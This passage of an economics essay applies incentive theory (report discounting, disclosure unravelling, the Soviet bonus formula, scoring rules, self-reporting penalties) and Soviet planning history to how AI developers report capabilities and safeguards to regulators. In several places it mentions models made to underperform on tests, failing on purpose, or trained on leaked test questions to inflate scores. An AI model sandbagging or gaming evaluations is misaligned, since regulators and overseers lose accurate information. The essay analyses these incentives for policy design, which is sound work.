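If motives vary a great deal, the weight does not settle when readers reset it each year from the previous year's reports, because they keep overshooting. In the model, this happens when var(k/c) is more than four times var(t). At nine times, the weight eventually alternates between about 0.87 and 0.13, so readers rely heavily on reports one year and very little the next. In that case, readers who moved only halfway to the new weight each year would settle at about 0.40.

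But slow learning also does harm when lying gets easier. Suppose c falls by half, perhaps because a new tool makes it easy to tune a model for a particular test. In the example with equal variances, a developer whose k/c was 1 had been exaggerating by 0.68. It now exaggerates by 1.36 until readers notice the change and put less weight on reports. The resting weight falls from 0.68 to 0.5, at which point the developer exaggerates by 1, still more than before. Reports also become less useful when developers grow more alike, because the real differences between them shrink while the amount of distortion stays the same.

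In the budget example, by contrast, the padding and the cuts can keep growing. The department needs a fixed $100,000 and can ask for any amount without penalty. If the officer notices the padding and cuts by 36% instead of 20%, the department asks for $156,250. If the officer cuts by 50%, it asks for $200,000. A developer is in a similar position when it needs a particular level of credit, such as the minimum score for a government contract, and gains little from exceeding it. The more readers discount its claims, the more it has to claim, until lying would hurt it more than the contract would help.

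Even a fixed cut does harm, because a department that has asked honestly for ten years still gets $80,000 for every $100,000 it needs and gains nothing from its record. Credulous readers also encourage inflation when the sender wants as much credit as possible, because the highest claim always works best on them. But Kartik showed that when the sender wants only slightly more than the truth justifies, some credulous readers can have the same effect as a penalty for lying, because they respond to an exaggerated claim more strongly than the sender wants.

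### When readers treat silence as bad news

Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom each published results in 1981 implying that readers can learn nearly everything from a developer that may stay silent, provided that it cannot lie and can prove what it says. Suppose capability runs from 1 to 5, each level is equally likely, and every developer wants to look capable. If all of them stayed silent, readers would guess 3. Developers at 4 and 5 would therefore disclose their levels, and the average among the silent ones would fall to 2. The 3s would then disclose, followed by the 2s, until readers could infer that any silent developer was a 1. Economists call this process unravelling.

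Readers are also likely to discount vague claims. In Kartik's extension of his model, readers respond to a range as though the truth were at its lower end. A company that says only that its safeguards block between 60% and 90% of attacks should expect readers to assume 60%.

Real readers are often less suspicious. In *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?*, Jin, Luca and Martin (2015) had people play this game in a laboratory for 45 rounds, changing partners and roles. The sender saw a number from 1 to 5 and could either report it truthfully or withhold it. The receiver then guessed the number. Receivers earned more for accurate guesses, and senders earned more for high ones. Senders withheld numbers more often than the theory predicts, and many receivers guessed far above the average of the withheld numbers. According to the 2021 journal version, senders' beliefs about how receivers would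 react were accurate on average, so those who withheld a number often had good reason to expect a guess that was too high.

When the experimenters revealed the true number after each round, play moved towards full disclosure. Telling receivers the average of the disclosed numbers made no difference, but showing them how often senders had reported each number improved their guesses and led senders to disclose more. A regulator could try something similar with AI by publishing how often developers reported a particular kind of result when it was good and when it was bad, but it would first have to learn the unreported results some other way.

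Disclosure costs can also stop unravelling, though *Random Disclosure Costs* (2026) stresses that they must be large enough to outweigh the benefit of disclosing. In the example with five levels, a cost of less than half a point changes nothing. If the cost is more than one point, a developer at 2 would rather let readers assume it is at 1. For an AI company, the cost might include giving rivals useful technical details.

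Readers also learn less from silence when a developer may have nothing to report, a problem that *Information Divergence and Endogenous Evolution of Asymmetric Information* (2026) traces to a 1985 paper by Ronald Dye. Suppose half of all developers never ran the test. Those at 1 and 2 that did run it can stay silent and pass for developers that didn't, and readers will rate any silent developer at about 2.6. The 2s then get a higher rating than they could by proving the truth. Current state laws allow this because they set no minimum for testing. A duty to run a specified test would remove the excuse of having no result, even if publishing the result stayed voluntary.

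Jin and colleagues collect several explanations for missing disclosures from earlier work. One is that some companies may avoid testing so that nobody can demand the results later. Another is that a company may withhold even good news, because publishing a result this year would make silence about a bad one next year harder to explain. This resembles the ratchet effect, except that readers' expectations rise instead of an official target.

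Proof can also be selective. In *What the Seller Won't Tell You*, Milgrom (2008) describes a furnace salesman with a chart showing that a particular model costs less over its lifetime. The chart may be accurate, but the salesman chose which chart to show. *When Life Gives You AI, Will You Turn It Into A Market for Lemons?* (2026) makes a similar point about AI companies, which can choose the test scores they publish and say less about limitations and safety risks. A reader with a full list of the tests the company ran could treat every missing score as a bad one, but a reader without the list may not realise that anything is missing.

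### Why ability is easier to hide than to fake

Unravelling depends on developers being able to prove how capable their models are. Solving a hard problem in front of a regulator proves that a model can do it, at least if the problem is new and the model gets no help. Failure is much weaker evidence that the model can't, because a capable model might fail on purpose or its developer might test it badly.

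This asymmetry helps investors more than regulators. A developer with a capable model can usually prove its capability to investors, so they have good reason to be suspicious of one that stays silent. When regulatory duties rise with capability, developers with weak models have the most reason to prove that their models are weak, but they have no way to demonstrate it. If the regulator treated silence as a sign of the highest capability, these developers would bear the heaviest duties along with the developers of strong models.

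Green and Laffont (1986), in *Partially Verifiable Information and Mechanism Design*, studied cases like this, where the claims people can make depend on the truth about them. Economists who design rules usually rely on the revelation principle, which holds that an incentive-compatible rule, under which everyone tells the truth, can achieve anything that a rule can achieve when people are free to misreport. Green and Laffont worked out when the principle still holds if some lies are impossible. Their condition is that whenever one type can pass for a second, and the second for a third, the first can also pass for the third.

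Hiding ability meets this condition because a level 5 model can pass for a level 4, a level 4 can pass for a level 3, and a level 5 can also pass for a level 3. If no model can pass for better than it is, the regulator only has to guard against understatement. A rule that rewards demonstrated ability then needs no penalty for exaggeration. If a rule instead places burdens on more capable models, it must make hiding ability unattractive.

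Modest exaggeration can violate the condition. Suppose that training on leaked test questions lets a developer score at most one level too high, and an agency wants to give contracts to every developer at level 4 or 5 and no others. If it requires a score of at least 4, developers at level 3 can cheat to qualify. If it requires a 5, developers at level 4 can cheat to qualify but those at level 3 cannot, so the right developers get contracts. But this works only if the developers at level 4 cheat, and any who report honestly get nothing. No rule based on these scores alone could select the right developers with everyone reporting honestly, because a developer at level 3 could always cheat to get the same score as an honest developer at level 4.

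Developers can exaggerate their safeguards more easily than their models' abilities. Half-hearted testing can make a weak safeguard look strong, just as it can make a capable model look weak. A regulator that imposes duties on capable or poorly protected models gives developers a reason to test both abilities and safeguards half-heartedly. Outsiders can correct only part of this, because they can prove that a safeguard is weak by breaking it, but if they fail, they may only have needed more time.

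## Payment rules that reward accurate forecasts

A regulator that cannot check a report when it arrives may be able to compare it with a later event, such as an outside test or an accident. It can then base payments on the comparison so that the developer expects to do best by reporting what it believes. Soviet planners introduced a bonus formula like this in 1971, and economists have since studied related rules for forecasters, lawbreakers and regulated monopolies.

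### The Soviet bonus formula

Paying a factory for beating its target gives the manager a reason to ask for an easy one. This happens even if the factory operates for only one year, so it is a separate problem from the ratchet effect. In *The new Soviet incentive model* (1976), Weitzman considered whether planners could drop targets and pay for output instead. He rejected the idea because planners have to coordinate production across factories. If a steel plant produces less than they expected, the factories that use its steel may have to stop, while unexpected extra steel is of little use. Planners therefore need accurate forecasts as well as high output.

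The reform had three stages. Planners first gave the enterprise a tentative target T₀, a tentative bonus B for meeting it, and three coefficients, α, β and γ. The enterprise then chose its own target T, and its planned bonus rose by β for each unit above the tentative target or fell by β for each unit below. Finally, it produced an amount y. It earned α for each unit above its chosen target, or lost γ for each unit of shortfall:

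bonus = B + β(T − T₀) + α(y − T) if y is at least T

bonus = B + β(T − T₀) − γ(T − y) if y is less than T

The formula works only if α is below β and β is below γ. If α were above β, each unit above the target would earn more than a unit included in it, so the enterprise would choose the lowest possible target. If γ were below β, the enterprise could promise units it could not make, gaining β for each and losing only γ. With the coefficients in the right order, an enterprise that knew exactly what it could produce would choose that amount as its target. Because α is above zero, it would also gain by producing more than the target.

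An enterprise is usually unsure how much it will produce. Let P be the chance that it meets its chosen target, and suppose it considers raising that target by one small unit. If it meets the target, it gains β but has one unit less of surplus, so it is better off by β − α. If it falls short, it gains β and loses γ, so it is worse off by γ − β. It should keep raising the target until the expected gain equals the expected loss:

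P(β − α) = (1 − P)(γ − β), which gives P = (γ − β)/(γ − α).

Soviet instructions required γ to be at least 30% above β and α to be at least 30% below it. With coefficients of 0.7, 1 and 1.3, P is 0.3/0.6, or one half. The enterprise therefore chooses its median output as its target, the level it is as likely to exceed as to miss.

A regulator could use the same formula to get a developer to forecast the score an outside tester will later measure. Suppose the regulator's tentative figure is 60 points, with a bonus of $1 million, and the coefficients are $70,000, $100,000 and $130,000 per point. The developer thinks its model is equally likely to score 60, 70 or 80.

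| Forecast | Bonus if the score is 60 | Bonus if it is 70 | Bonus if it is 80 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | $1.0 million | $1.7 million | $2.4 million | $1.7 million |
| 70 | $0.7 million | $2.0 million | $2.7 million | $1.8 million |
| 80 | $0.4 million | $1.7 million | $3.0 million | $1.7 million |

The developer does best by forecasting 70, its median. But forecasting 10 points too low costs it only $100,000 on average, so a modest benefit from looking less capable would be enough to change its answer.

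*The U.S. Versus the Soviet Incentive Models* (Hildebrandt, 1976) showed that the enterprise faces the same problem as a shopkeeper deciding how much stock to hold. Forecasting too much costs γ − β per unit, like unsold goods, and forecasting too little costs β − α, like missed sales. A regulator can choose which mistake costs more. If it worries most about being unprepared for a dangerous model, it might want a forecast that the model has only a 10% chance of reaching. Setting α, β and γ to $10,000, $100,000 and $110,000 would produce one.

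Weitzman recommended basing β on the value of a unit promised in advance, α on the value of an unexpected unit, and γ on the cost of an unexpected shortfall. He found no evidence that Soviet planners had seriously analysed how to set them. He also suggested using the formula in US government contracts, for example to learn early what an experimental nuclear reactor would cost. American agencies already paid contractors for performance, including in the moon programme, but Hildebrandt noted that they had not paid contractors for predicting their performance. He thought accurate predictions were worth paying for because the government has to prepare for new equipment before it arrives, for instance by training maintenance crews.

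### Tests that the developer can influence

The formula pays more for a higher score, which is a problem if the test measures a dangerous ability. The regulator could remove this reward and charge only for errors, at $30,000 per point in either direction. The developer would still forecast its median. But if it forecast 70 and its model was on course to score 80, it could avoid a $300,000 charge by making the model underperform. Under the original formula, it would have earned $700,000 for those 10 extra points. The regulator must therefore either reward dangerous ability or prevent the developer from influencing the test.

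A developer can also push a score up. In Weitzman's model, an enterprise that is about to fall short will work harder if the effort costs less than the penalty. Suppose extra work costs the developer $110,000 per point and the penalty is $130,000. The lower figure then replaces γ, and P falls to 25%. The developer forecasts a score that it has only a 25% chance of reaching without extra work, and makes up any shortfall. This helps in a factory because planners can rely on the target. But a developer might make up the shortfall by training its model on similar questions, which could raise the score much more than the underlying ability.

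Hildebrandt mentions a contract that gave police officers in Orange, California, a 1% raise for every 3% fall in rape, robbery, burglary and car theft. Police forces usually compile their own crime figures, so officers could have earned the raise by preventing crimes or by recording fewer of them.

A risk-averse enterprise chooses a lower target than the formula predicts, because a large loss matters more to it than an equal gain. If planners do not know how risk-averse it is, they can conclude only that its chance of meeting the target is at least (γ − β)/(γ − α). A small company that depends on the bonus may therefore forecast a lower score than a large one with the same model.

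### When a forecast affects later demands

Weitzman left the ratchet effect out of his analysis by assuming that the enterprise cared only about the current plan. The reform was supposed to fix the coefficients for five years, which would have delayed the ratchet but not removed it. The instructions also vaguely allowed planners to reassign targets in extraordinary situations.

Even a small later cost distorts the forecast. Suppose each point the developer adds to its forecast brings $15,000 in extra regulatory costs. The developer now gains only $85,000 per point, so it lowers its forecast from a score it has a 50% chance of reaching to one it has a 75% chance of reaching. At $30,000 per point, it forecasts the lowest score it thinks possible. If the extra costs depended on the measured score instead and exceeded $70,000 per point, the developer would lose money on every point above its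 forecast and would have a reason to score lower on the test.

*Design of incentive schemes and the new Soviet Incentive model* (Holmstrom, 1982) found that letting an enterprise revise its target generally works better than fixing the target for it. But this result also depends on commitment, because Holmstrom assumed that the planner would stick to the announced scheme. According to lecture slides by Grigoriadis, the Soviet reform failed because ambitious choices led to higher targets in the next period. In *Pay For Performance and Beyond* (2018), Holmstrom recalls that his own early attempt to improve the incentives around investment planning failed.

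### Scoring rules

Some reports give a probability, such as the chance that a model will contribute to a disaster within a year. A scoring rule pays or charges the forecaster based on that probability and what later happens. *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation* (Gneiting and Raftery, 2005) defines a rule as proper if forecasters get their best expected score by stating what they believe, and strictly proper if every other answer gives a worse expected score.

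Many simple rules fail this test. Suppose a forecaster earns $1 multiplied by the probability it gave to whatever happened. If it believes an event has a 60% chance, it expects to earn 52 cents by saying so and 60 cents by saying 100%. *Scoring Rules* presents the quadratic rule, which penalises the square of the error, as a correction for this kind of exaggeration. According to *Proper scoring rules for estimation* (2025), the forecasting site Good Judgment Open uses the quadratic rule, while Metaculus uses a logarithmic one.

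For a disaster that either happens or does not, let q be the probability that the developer reports, p the probability it believes and S the stake. Under the quadratic rule, the developer pays S(1 − q)² if the disaster happens and Sq² if it does not. On average it expects to pay

S × [p(1 − p) + (q − p)²].

The developer's report affects only the last term, which is zero when q equals p. The developer therefore does best by reporting honestly, but a false report about a rare event costs it very little. If the stake is $1 billion and the developer reports 0.1% when it believes 1%, it expects to lose $1 billion × 0.009², or $81,000, by misreporting.

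Even that small penalty applies only if the developer can pay after a disaster. It would then owe about $998 million if it had reported 0.1% and $980 million if it had reported 1%. In a year without a disaster, it would owe $1,000 or $100,000 respectively. If a disaster would bankrupt the company whatever it had reported, it has reason to consider only what it would owe in years without one. Falsely reporting 0.1% then saves it $99,000 with a probability of 99%, so the expected loss of $81,000 becomes an expected gain of about $98,000.

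A logarithmic rule is harsher on forecasters who call an event nearly impossible. The developer pays an amount proportional to −ln q if the disaster happens and −ln(1 − q) if it does not. Suppose the regulator scales the rule so that a developer that reported 0.1% would again owe $1 billion after a disaster. A developer that believes the risk is 1% but reports 0.1% then pays about $2 million more in expectation than if it had reported truthfully, 25 times the penalty under the quadratic rule. But the charge has no ceiling, which makes the bankruptcy problem worse. A developer that reported 0.001% would owe about $1.7 billion after a disaster.

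A false report about a rare event is hard to detect from experience. The chance of ten years without a disaster is about 90% if the annual risk is 1%, and 99% if it is 0.1%. Forecasts of more frequent events are easier to check. Suppose a developer thinks that outside testers have a 30% chance of breaking its safeguards within a week but reports 3%. Under the quadratic rule, with a stake of only $10 million, this false report would cost the developer $729,000, nine times as much as the false report about a disaster. The regulator would still have to judge how much a broken safeguard adds to the risk of disaster.

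The regulator can check a developer's report without repeating every test. If a company reports that its model solves 70% of 1,000 tasks, an outside tester can run a few of those tasks, chosen at random, and apply the quadratic rule to each result. A false figure will still cost the company money on average, though luck affects the payment more when the sample is small.

A scoring rule can also give a developer a financial reason to do research, if the stake is large enough. Suppose a developer knows only that a safeguard's chance of failing is either 10% or 50%, and that the two are equally likely. Without further work it would report 30%. Finding out which figure is right would reduce its expected charge by 4% of the stake, because each figure is 0.2 away from 0.3 and 0.2² is 0.04. With a stake of $10 million, the developer gains from the research only if it costs less than $400,000.

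*Optimal Forecasting Incentives* (Osband, 1989) studies a planner who cannot see how expert a forecaster is or how much research the forecaster has done. Osband found that competition between forecasters tends to be much more valuable to the planner than a set of contracts from which forecasters choose according to their expertise. This suggests a regulator might do better to pay outside evaluators for competing forecasts than to refine its contract with the developer.

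Scoring rules are least reliable when the forecaster cares about what the reader will do with the forecast. Suppose a regulator adds duties that cost a developer $180,000 for each percentage point of disaster risk the developer reports. Even with a stake of $1 billion under the quadratic rule, a developer that believes the risk is 1% does best by reporting 0.1%. If the duties cost $200,000 or more per point, it does best by reporting zero.

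A regulator that knew the exact cost of the duties could reimburse the developer, which would then have no reason to understate the risk. Boutilier (2012) showed that a reader who acts on a forecast cannot in general guarantee honesty without fully knowing the forecaster's interests, but that partial knowledge limits how far the forecast can differ from what the forecaster believes. Suppose the regulator knows only that the duties cost between $100,000 and $260,000 per point, and pays back $180,000. The developer can then gain at most $80,000 per point by distorting its report, and will distort it by at most 0.4 percentage points. That error would be small for a risk of 30% but serious for a risk of 1%.

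### Lower penalties for companies that report themselves

Developers also have to report past events, such as safety incidents and rule violations. The regulator can charge a company less if it comes forward. *Optimal Law Enforcement with Self-Reporting of Behavior* (Kaplow and Shavell, 1994) compares the charge for reporting a violation with the penalty a silent company should expect. If the chance of detection is 20% and the fine is $50 million, silence costs $10 million on average. A company should therefore report if the charge is just under $10 million.

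Because the two amounts are nearly equal, breaking the rule remains almost as unattractive as before. The regulator saves money because it need not investigate companies that confess, and it may be able to limit the harm if it hears of an incident early. A risk-averse company also benefits from paying a known amount instead of risking a large fine, so the regulator could charge it somewhat more than $10 million. If investigators sometimes miss a violation, the charge has to be lower. For example, if the chance of an investigation is 20% and a quarter of investigations miss the violation, the charge should be at most $7.5 million.

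Kaplow and Shavell thought the penalty reductions offered in practice were often too small to make reporting worthwhile. They also pointed out that a company may not realise it has broken a rule, or may know its own violation is unusually hard to detect. A company that puts its chance of detection at 5% will report only if the charge is $2.5 million or less. If the regulator offered that charge to everyone, a company with a 20% chance of detection would also pay $2.5 million, and the rule would deter it much less.

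A company might also confess to a minor violation to hide a serious one. Kaplow and Shavell therefore concluded that regulators should investigate some of the companies that report minor violations, and investigate those that report nothing most often. Suppose the maximum fine is $50 million, and a company that reports a violation pays $10 million for the most serious kind and $4 million for a lesser one. Their formula then requires the regulator to investigate 20% of companies that report nothing, 13% of those that report the lesser violation, and none of those that report the most serious one.

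David Baron and David Besanko's work on auditing firms' costs supports a similar conclusion. As Caillaud, Guesnerie and colleagues explain in *Government Intervention in Production and Incentives Theory* (1987), a regulator that could impose unlimited penalties would need to audit very rarely. When the law caps penalties, the best policy is to audit every firm whose claimed productivity is suspiciously low and leave the others alone. By the same reasoning, an AI regulator with limited fines should audit developers that report low capability or no incidents.

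Reduced penalties do not help much if reporting brings expensive new duties. Suppose a developer that reports an incident must adopt safeguards costing $15 million. That is more than the $10 million it expects to lose by staying silent, so it will not report even if the regulator waives the fine. Imposing the same safeguards on companies that get caught raises the expected cost of silence only to 20% of $65 million, or $13 million. The regulator would still have to pay the company $2 million to report, or increase the fine or the chance of detection.

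### How a menu works

A regulator can offer a firm a menu of contracts and learn the firm's type from its choice. Laffont and Tirole (1986), in *Using Cost Observation to Regulate Firms*, applied this idea to a monopoly whose regulator can observe its spending but not its efficiency or effort. The Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences (2014) describes their solution as letting the firm choose from such a menu, so that its choice makes up for what the regulator does not know. Laffont and Tirole's 1988 model has the same setting.

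Caillaud and colleagues explain that under each contract, the firm receives a fixed payment and bears a share of its costs. A more efficient firm picks a contract with a larger fixed payment and a larger share, because it expects its costs to be low. Bearing a larger share also gives the firm more reason to save money.

Suppose a project would normally cost an efficient firm $100 million and a less efficient firm $110 million. Either firm could save $10 million, but only if its managers made an extra effort, for which they would want $4 million. The regulator lets the firm choose between a contract that reimburses all its costs and one that pays a fixed price of $95 million.

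The efficient firm takes the fixed price, spends $90 million, and comes out $1 million ahead after accounting for its managers' effort. The less efficient firm would lose $9 million at that price, so it chooses reimbursement and makes no special effort. If both types are equally likely, the regulator pays $102.5 million on average. Reimbursing everyone would cost $105 million, and a single fixed price that both firms would accept would cost $104 million. In practice, contracts are often this simple. Gagnepain, Ivaldi and Martimort report that the local authorities they studied used only cost-plus and fixed-price contracts, and note that menus of such linear contracts can perform nearly as well as more complicated ones.

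The Soviet bonus formula is also a menu, because choosing a target means choosing how much to receive at each level of output.

A menu cannot sort firms if the ones the regulator wants to do more are less willing than the others to do it. Caillaud and colleagues describe a firm run by its workers, who want to maximise income per worker. The regulator wants more productive firms to employ more people, but those firms are less willing to expand for a given payment. The best available policy is to set the same number of workers for every firm and not try to learn which firms are productive.

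The same difficulty could arise if a regulator paid developers to delay releases. Suppose a delay would cost the developer of a dangerous and profitable model $30 million, and the developer of a safer model $6 million. The regulator wants to delay only the dangerous model, but any payment large enough to persuade its developer would also attract the other one. A menu would work better if the developer of the dangerous model could adopt the required safeguards more cheaply than the other developer.

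### What each rule requires

| Condition | Bonus formula | Scoring rule | Reduced penalty | Menu |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| An outcome that someone can check | A measured score | An event that clearly happens or does not | A violation that investigators can find | Costs or results that determine the payment |
| No control over the measurement | The developer cannot tune the model to the test or make it underperform | It cannot hide or stage the event | It cannot destroy the evidence | It cannot inflate its costs or move them between projects |
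| Ability to pay | It can pay for a shortfall | It can still pay after a disaster | It can pay the full fine if caught | It can absorb losses on a fixed price |
| Tolerance of risk | Needed, or it forecasts too low | Needed, or it overstates small risks | Not needed, since caution favours reporting | Needed, or efficient firms may avoid the fixed price |
| A developer that knows its own type | It knows the likely range of scores | It has a well-founded probability | It knows that it broke the rule | It knows its likely costs before it chooses |
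| No later use of the report against it | A high forecast does not bring harder demands | A high reported risk does not bring uncompensated duties | The charge and any new duties together cost less than silence | Choosing a demanding contract does not bring harsher terms |

AI developers often won't meet the condition of knowing their own type, because new models surprise the people who build them. A developer that is merely unsure can still report its median estimate honestly. The rules work less well when a developer hasn't tested its model enough to know how unsure it should be, unless the payment covers the cost of more testing.

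To meet the condition about later use, the regulator has to make a commitment, as in the ratchet models. It could announce in advance which duties follow from each forecast and adjust the payments to match. In the test-score example, if each extra point in the forecast adds duties that cost the developer $15,000, raising β from $100,000 to $115,000 would restore the developer's incentive to forecast its median. But the regulator would have to know the cost of the duties, and the developer would gain by overstating it.

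## The record of Soviet planning

From the end of the 1920s, the Soviet Union ran its industry on yearly and quarterly targets. The Politburo chose broad priorities, the State Planning Committee (Gosplan) turned them into targets for each ministry, and the ministries divided those targets among their enterprises. Planners depended on the enterprises for much of the information they needed to set the targets.

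For decades, outsiders learned how factories worked under this system largely from emigrants. Berliner's *Factory and Manager in the USSR* (1957) drew on published Soviet materials and on seven months spent among former Soviet citizens living as displaced persons in Germany. Most of them knew the factories of the 1930s and early 1940s, and because they had chosen not to go home, they may have dwelt on the system's faults. Since the 1990s, historians have been able to compare such accounts with the files of the ministries and the Communist Party.

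### Bargaining over targets and supplies

*Soviet Planning Archives* (Markevich and Gregory, 2003) reconstructs the planning calendar of the 1930s from government files, including those of the two largest industrial ministries. Gosplan prepared its first figures in the summer and bargained with the ministries until December. The plan year began on January 1, but many enterprises received their "final" targets in March or later. In mid-September 1938, the offices that supervised heavy industry had approved only 71.5% of enterprise plans. In the meantime, factories worked from drafts that almost any of their superiors could change.

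Planners set targets from the achieved level, adding an increase to last period's output. Grigoriadis sums up the rule as "Always up, never down." By Berliner's figures, a factory director who missed a monthly target by one percentage point usually lost a bonus worth 20–50% of basic salary. Directors therefore wanted slack, the gap between what they expected to achieve and the easier target they asked for.

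Every plan brought thousands of petitions for lower targets or more supplies. In 1935 the Gorky region asked to cut its timber target from 25 to 23 million cubic metres, citing a shortage of horses and long distances to the rivers. A commission that included the chairman of Gosplan and the timber minister refused the cut but gave the region 50 more tractors. Markevich and Gregory call this outcome typical of the period, so petitioners could benefit from pleading hardship even when their targets stayed the same.

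Planners also raised targets partway through a period. Midway through one quarter of 1937, the metals administration raised the Dzerzhinsky steel plant's target for marketed output by 30%. A tin factory protested when its quarterly target was raised twice. These cases show that planners did not stick to their own targets, but they are weak evidence of a ratchet effect. Officials often raised a factory's target because they needed more of a product or because another factory had fallen short, rather than because the first had done well.

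Hidden capacity is better evidence of the ratchet effect. Managers kept undeclared equipment, materials and workers in reserve. They hid these reserves partly because planners would have ordered them into use. *Forging Success* (Harrison, 2010) describes a textile factory that met its plan with unauthorised machines and a cotton farm in Uzbekistan that inflated its yields by sowing undeclared land. But reserves also protected factories against late deliveries and sudden target increases, so their existence cannot show how strong the ratchet effect was.

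Enterprises and ministries also asked for more supplies than they needed. When the Soviet Union began making motor vehicles in the early 1930s, the ministry that produced them requested nearly the whole year's output for its own use.

### Rushes and false figures

Monthly targets led to "storming", a burst of frantic work at the end of each period. Berliner described factories that stormed to meet the target and repeatedly put off essential maintenance. Builders in the city of Chelyabinsk likewise finished more than half of the 1960 housing plan in December. Officials accepted 36 apartment blocks that lacked floors, plaster, water or heating, and some had no roofs.

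When storming was not enough, managers reported output that did not exist. Berliner's witnesses considered inventing a figure outright a serious crime that few people risked. But managers commonly "borrowed" output from the next period by leaving the books open for a few extra days.

Harrison tested this account against two sets of secret records. The first contains summaries of 59 of the 160 trials for false reporting that Soviet courts held between October 1946 and June 1947, during a short campaign against the practice. The second contains 88 cases from 1943 to 1962 that Communist Party investigators considered proven. Where the records give a figure, the fraud averaged 25% of the plan in the trials and 22% in the party cases.

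These averages probably exaggerate the size of a typical fraud. Officials in the Russian republic listed 121 trials but described only about a quarter, and they may well have picked the most striking. The party cases began as complaints that reached Moscow, and more than half of those with a known location came from the fifth of the population nearest the capital. Both sets of cases also leave out everyone who escaped detection. Harrison infers that small frauds were far more common than they appear in the records, which would fit what Berliner heard.

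One of the party cases shows how borrowing worked. A tank factory in Chelyabinsk reported on August 31, 1943 that it had met its August plan, but it finished the work only on September 15. On the last day of September it still had 44% of its September plan to complete. The regional party secretary told the director to catch up by October 5. On October 2 the factory reported that it had produced 100.3% of its September target, but it did not reach the target until October 15.

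Larger schemes needed a cooperative buyer. In 1960 farms in the Ovruch district of Ukraine sold the state 2,000 tons of potatoes on paper, at 340 rubles a ton, and promised to deliver them in the spring. The potatoes never came, so the farms paid a penalty of 700 rubles a ton. The farms lost 720,000 rubles, but they and the purchasing office could both report meeting their plans. Local officials arranged the deal because their reputations depended on it.

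The same manager could therefore have reason to understate a plant's capacity before the plan was fixed and to overstate its output afterwards. Kushnirsky (1982) gives an example in *Soviet Planning* from before 1965, when unfinished goods counted towards output. Managers understated the volume of these goods in their planning accounts and overstated it in their final ones. An AI developer could face similar incentives to understate a model's dangerous abilities while a regulator decides what to require, and to overstate its safeguards once the requirements apply.

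False reports rarely claimed much more than the target. In the 16 party cases with a figure, the lowest claim was 100% of the plan and the median was 100.9%. Harrison takes this as support for Weitzman's ratchet model, but the clustering could have other causes. These managers had fallen short of the plan, and each additional fictional ton would have given the buyer more to hide.

In 1956 the economist Alec Nove argued that Soviet managers had no reason to falsify more in one year than in another, so false reports would raise the level of output in official statistics but not its growth rate. A reader could correct for such uniform padding by subtracting it. Harrison's party cases, however, came in three waves, during the war, in 1952 and around 1960. The average loss per case was higher in the years with more cases, which suggests that the waves did not just reflect more policing, since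 a crackdown should bring in smaller offences. Harrison suspects that managers copied one another. If so, a planner who marked every report down by the same amount would have been too harsh in some years and too lenient in others.

Punishment for fraud was severe at some times and mild at others. In the campaign of 1946–47, courts convicted 242 of the first 249 people they tried and sentenced four to death. At other times the party settled four cases in five with a transfer to another post or something milder, and Harrison found no relation between the penalty and the size of the fraud. Superiors who needed to report good results had little interest in exposing bad ones, and the state was short of experienced managers.

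### How planners answered, and whether they discounted

Kushnirsky gives the clearest account of mutual discounting in Soviet planning. He worked for almost 14 years at a branch of Gosplan's research institute before emigrating, so he saw the bargaining from the planners' side. His account concerns the norms for how much material an enterprise could use per unit of output. Supervisors could not check the technical documents behind these norms, so Gosplan approved the previous year's actual use minus an obligatory cut. Enterprises responded by setting their norms high enough to leave them sufficient material after the cut.

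This insider's account describes a routine but gives no figures for the padding or the cuts. The archives give a rough idea of the scale. The minister for heavy industry was dismayed to learn that his enterprises had met their production plans for several years with only 40–50% of the supplies they had requested. Taken at face value, these figures imply that the enterprises had requested two to two and a half times what they needed. The true ratio was probably lower, because factories also drew on hidden stocks and obtained materials through personal connections.

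The minister's dismay also suggests that he had not known how far to mark the requests down. His supply director described working by trial and error, giving one branch of industry 100 units and another 90, then reversing the amounts the next quarter to see what happened. These officials knew that the requests were padded but seem to have had little idea by how much, unlike readers in the inflation models, who know how biased reports are on average and correct for it.

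For output targets, the claim that planners and managers each discounted what the other said is mostly an inference. Planners set taut targets, close to the limit of what an enterprise could do, and managers asked for easy ones, as one would expect if each side allowed for the other's bias. But planners also set high targets because they believed that a demanding plan had a "mobilizing effect" of its own, and because their leaders wanted fast growth.

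Some top leaders did not discount the claims they received from below. In the late 1950s Nikita Khrushchev wanted the Soviet Union to match American meat consumption, and Aleksei Larionov, the party chief of Riazan province, promised enormous deliveries. Khrushchev believed the promise and endorsed it in public, and other regions made similar ones. Officials counted the same meat several times as it moved between provinces, and farms slaughtered much of their livestock. The scheme collapsed in early 1961, and Larionov shot himself. Khrushchev's political stake in believing the figures may explain his credulity better than any failure to understand the incentives.

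Planners also tried to measure capacity themselves. In the late 1960s Gosplan had Kushnirsky's institute investigate how demanding an enterprise's targets should be. Kushnirsky regarded this as an admission that bonuses had failed to make enterprises propose high targets. One group sent inspection teams to representative factories, while another looked for a single index of how demanding a plan was. He thought the search for an index was hopeless from the start and the inspections were more successful.

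### What happened to the 1971 bonus reform

The formula Weitzman analysed was meant to get enterprises to volunteer demanding targets, and it would work only if its terms stayed stable. In the system Kushnirsky describes, the five-year plan set a basic bonus fund for each year. An enterprise could enlarge the fund by adopting annual targets above those in the five-year plan, and lost part of it by adopting lower ones. From 1973, fixed coefficients determined the size of these adjustments.

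Planners made so many exceptions to the formula that it is unclear how many enterprises worked under its textbook form. Clothing factories received bonuses based on total sales rather than growth, because their growth depended on the price and quality of their suppliers' fabric. Coal mines had special accounting prices that guaranteed them a minimum bonus. A Gosplan commission had to approve each departure from the basic rules.

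The bonus terms also changed. Kushnirsky reports that the bonus rate for meeting the same target varied substantially over time, and that enterprises in the same industry were under different systems. From 1967, ministries could also change an enterprise's output targets during the year with Gosplan's approval. In 1976–77 planners added a deduction for missed deliveries, which cost enterprises 128 million rubles in 1979 but had little effect on deliveries. A 1979 decree then reorganised the scheme around labour productivity, product quality and deliveries, after which, by Kushnirsky's count, five indicators affected the bonus.

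Observers disagree about why the reform faded. Grigoriadis blames the ratchet effect, while Kushnirsky puts more weight on the number of indicators and on some 30 special bonus funds, which let managers who lost one bonus make it up with another. He also argues that rewards for high targets mainly led enterprises to demand more resources, since nobody bore the cost of wasting them.

Domar (1972), in *On the Optimal Compensation of a Socialist Manager*, had anticipated a related problem. In his scheme the manager earns a bonus on both profits and sales, and the planner adjusts the weight on each after seeing the results. A manager who works out the planner's rule may accept a smaller bonus now to get better weights later. Domar suggested keeping the size of the bonus nearly constant whenever the weights changed, so that managers would gain little from this strategy.

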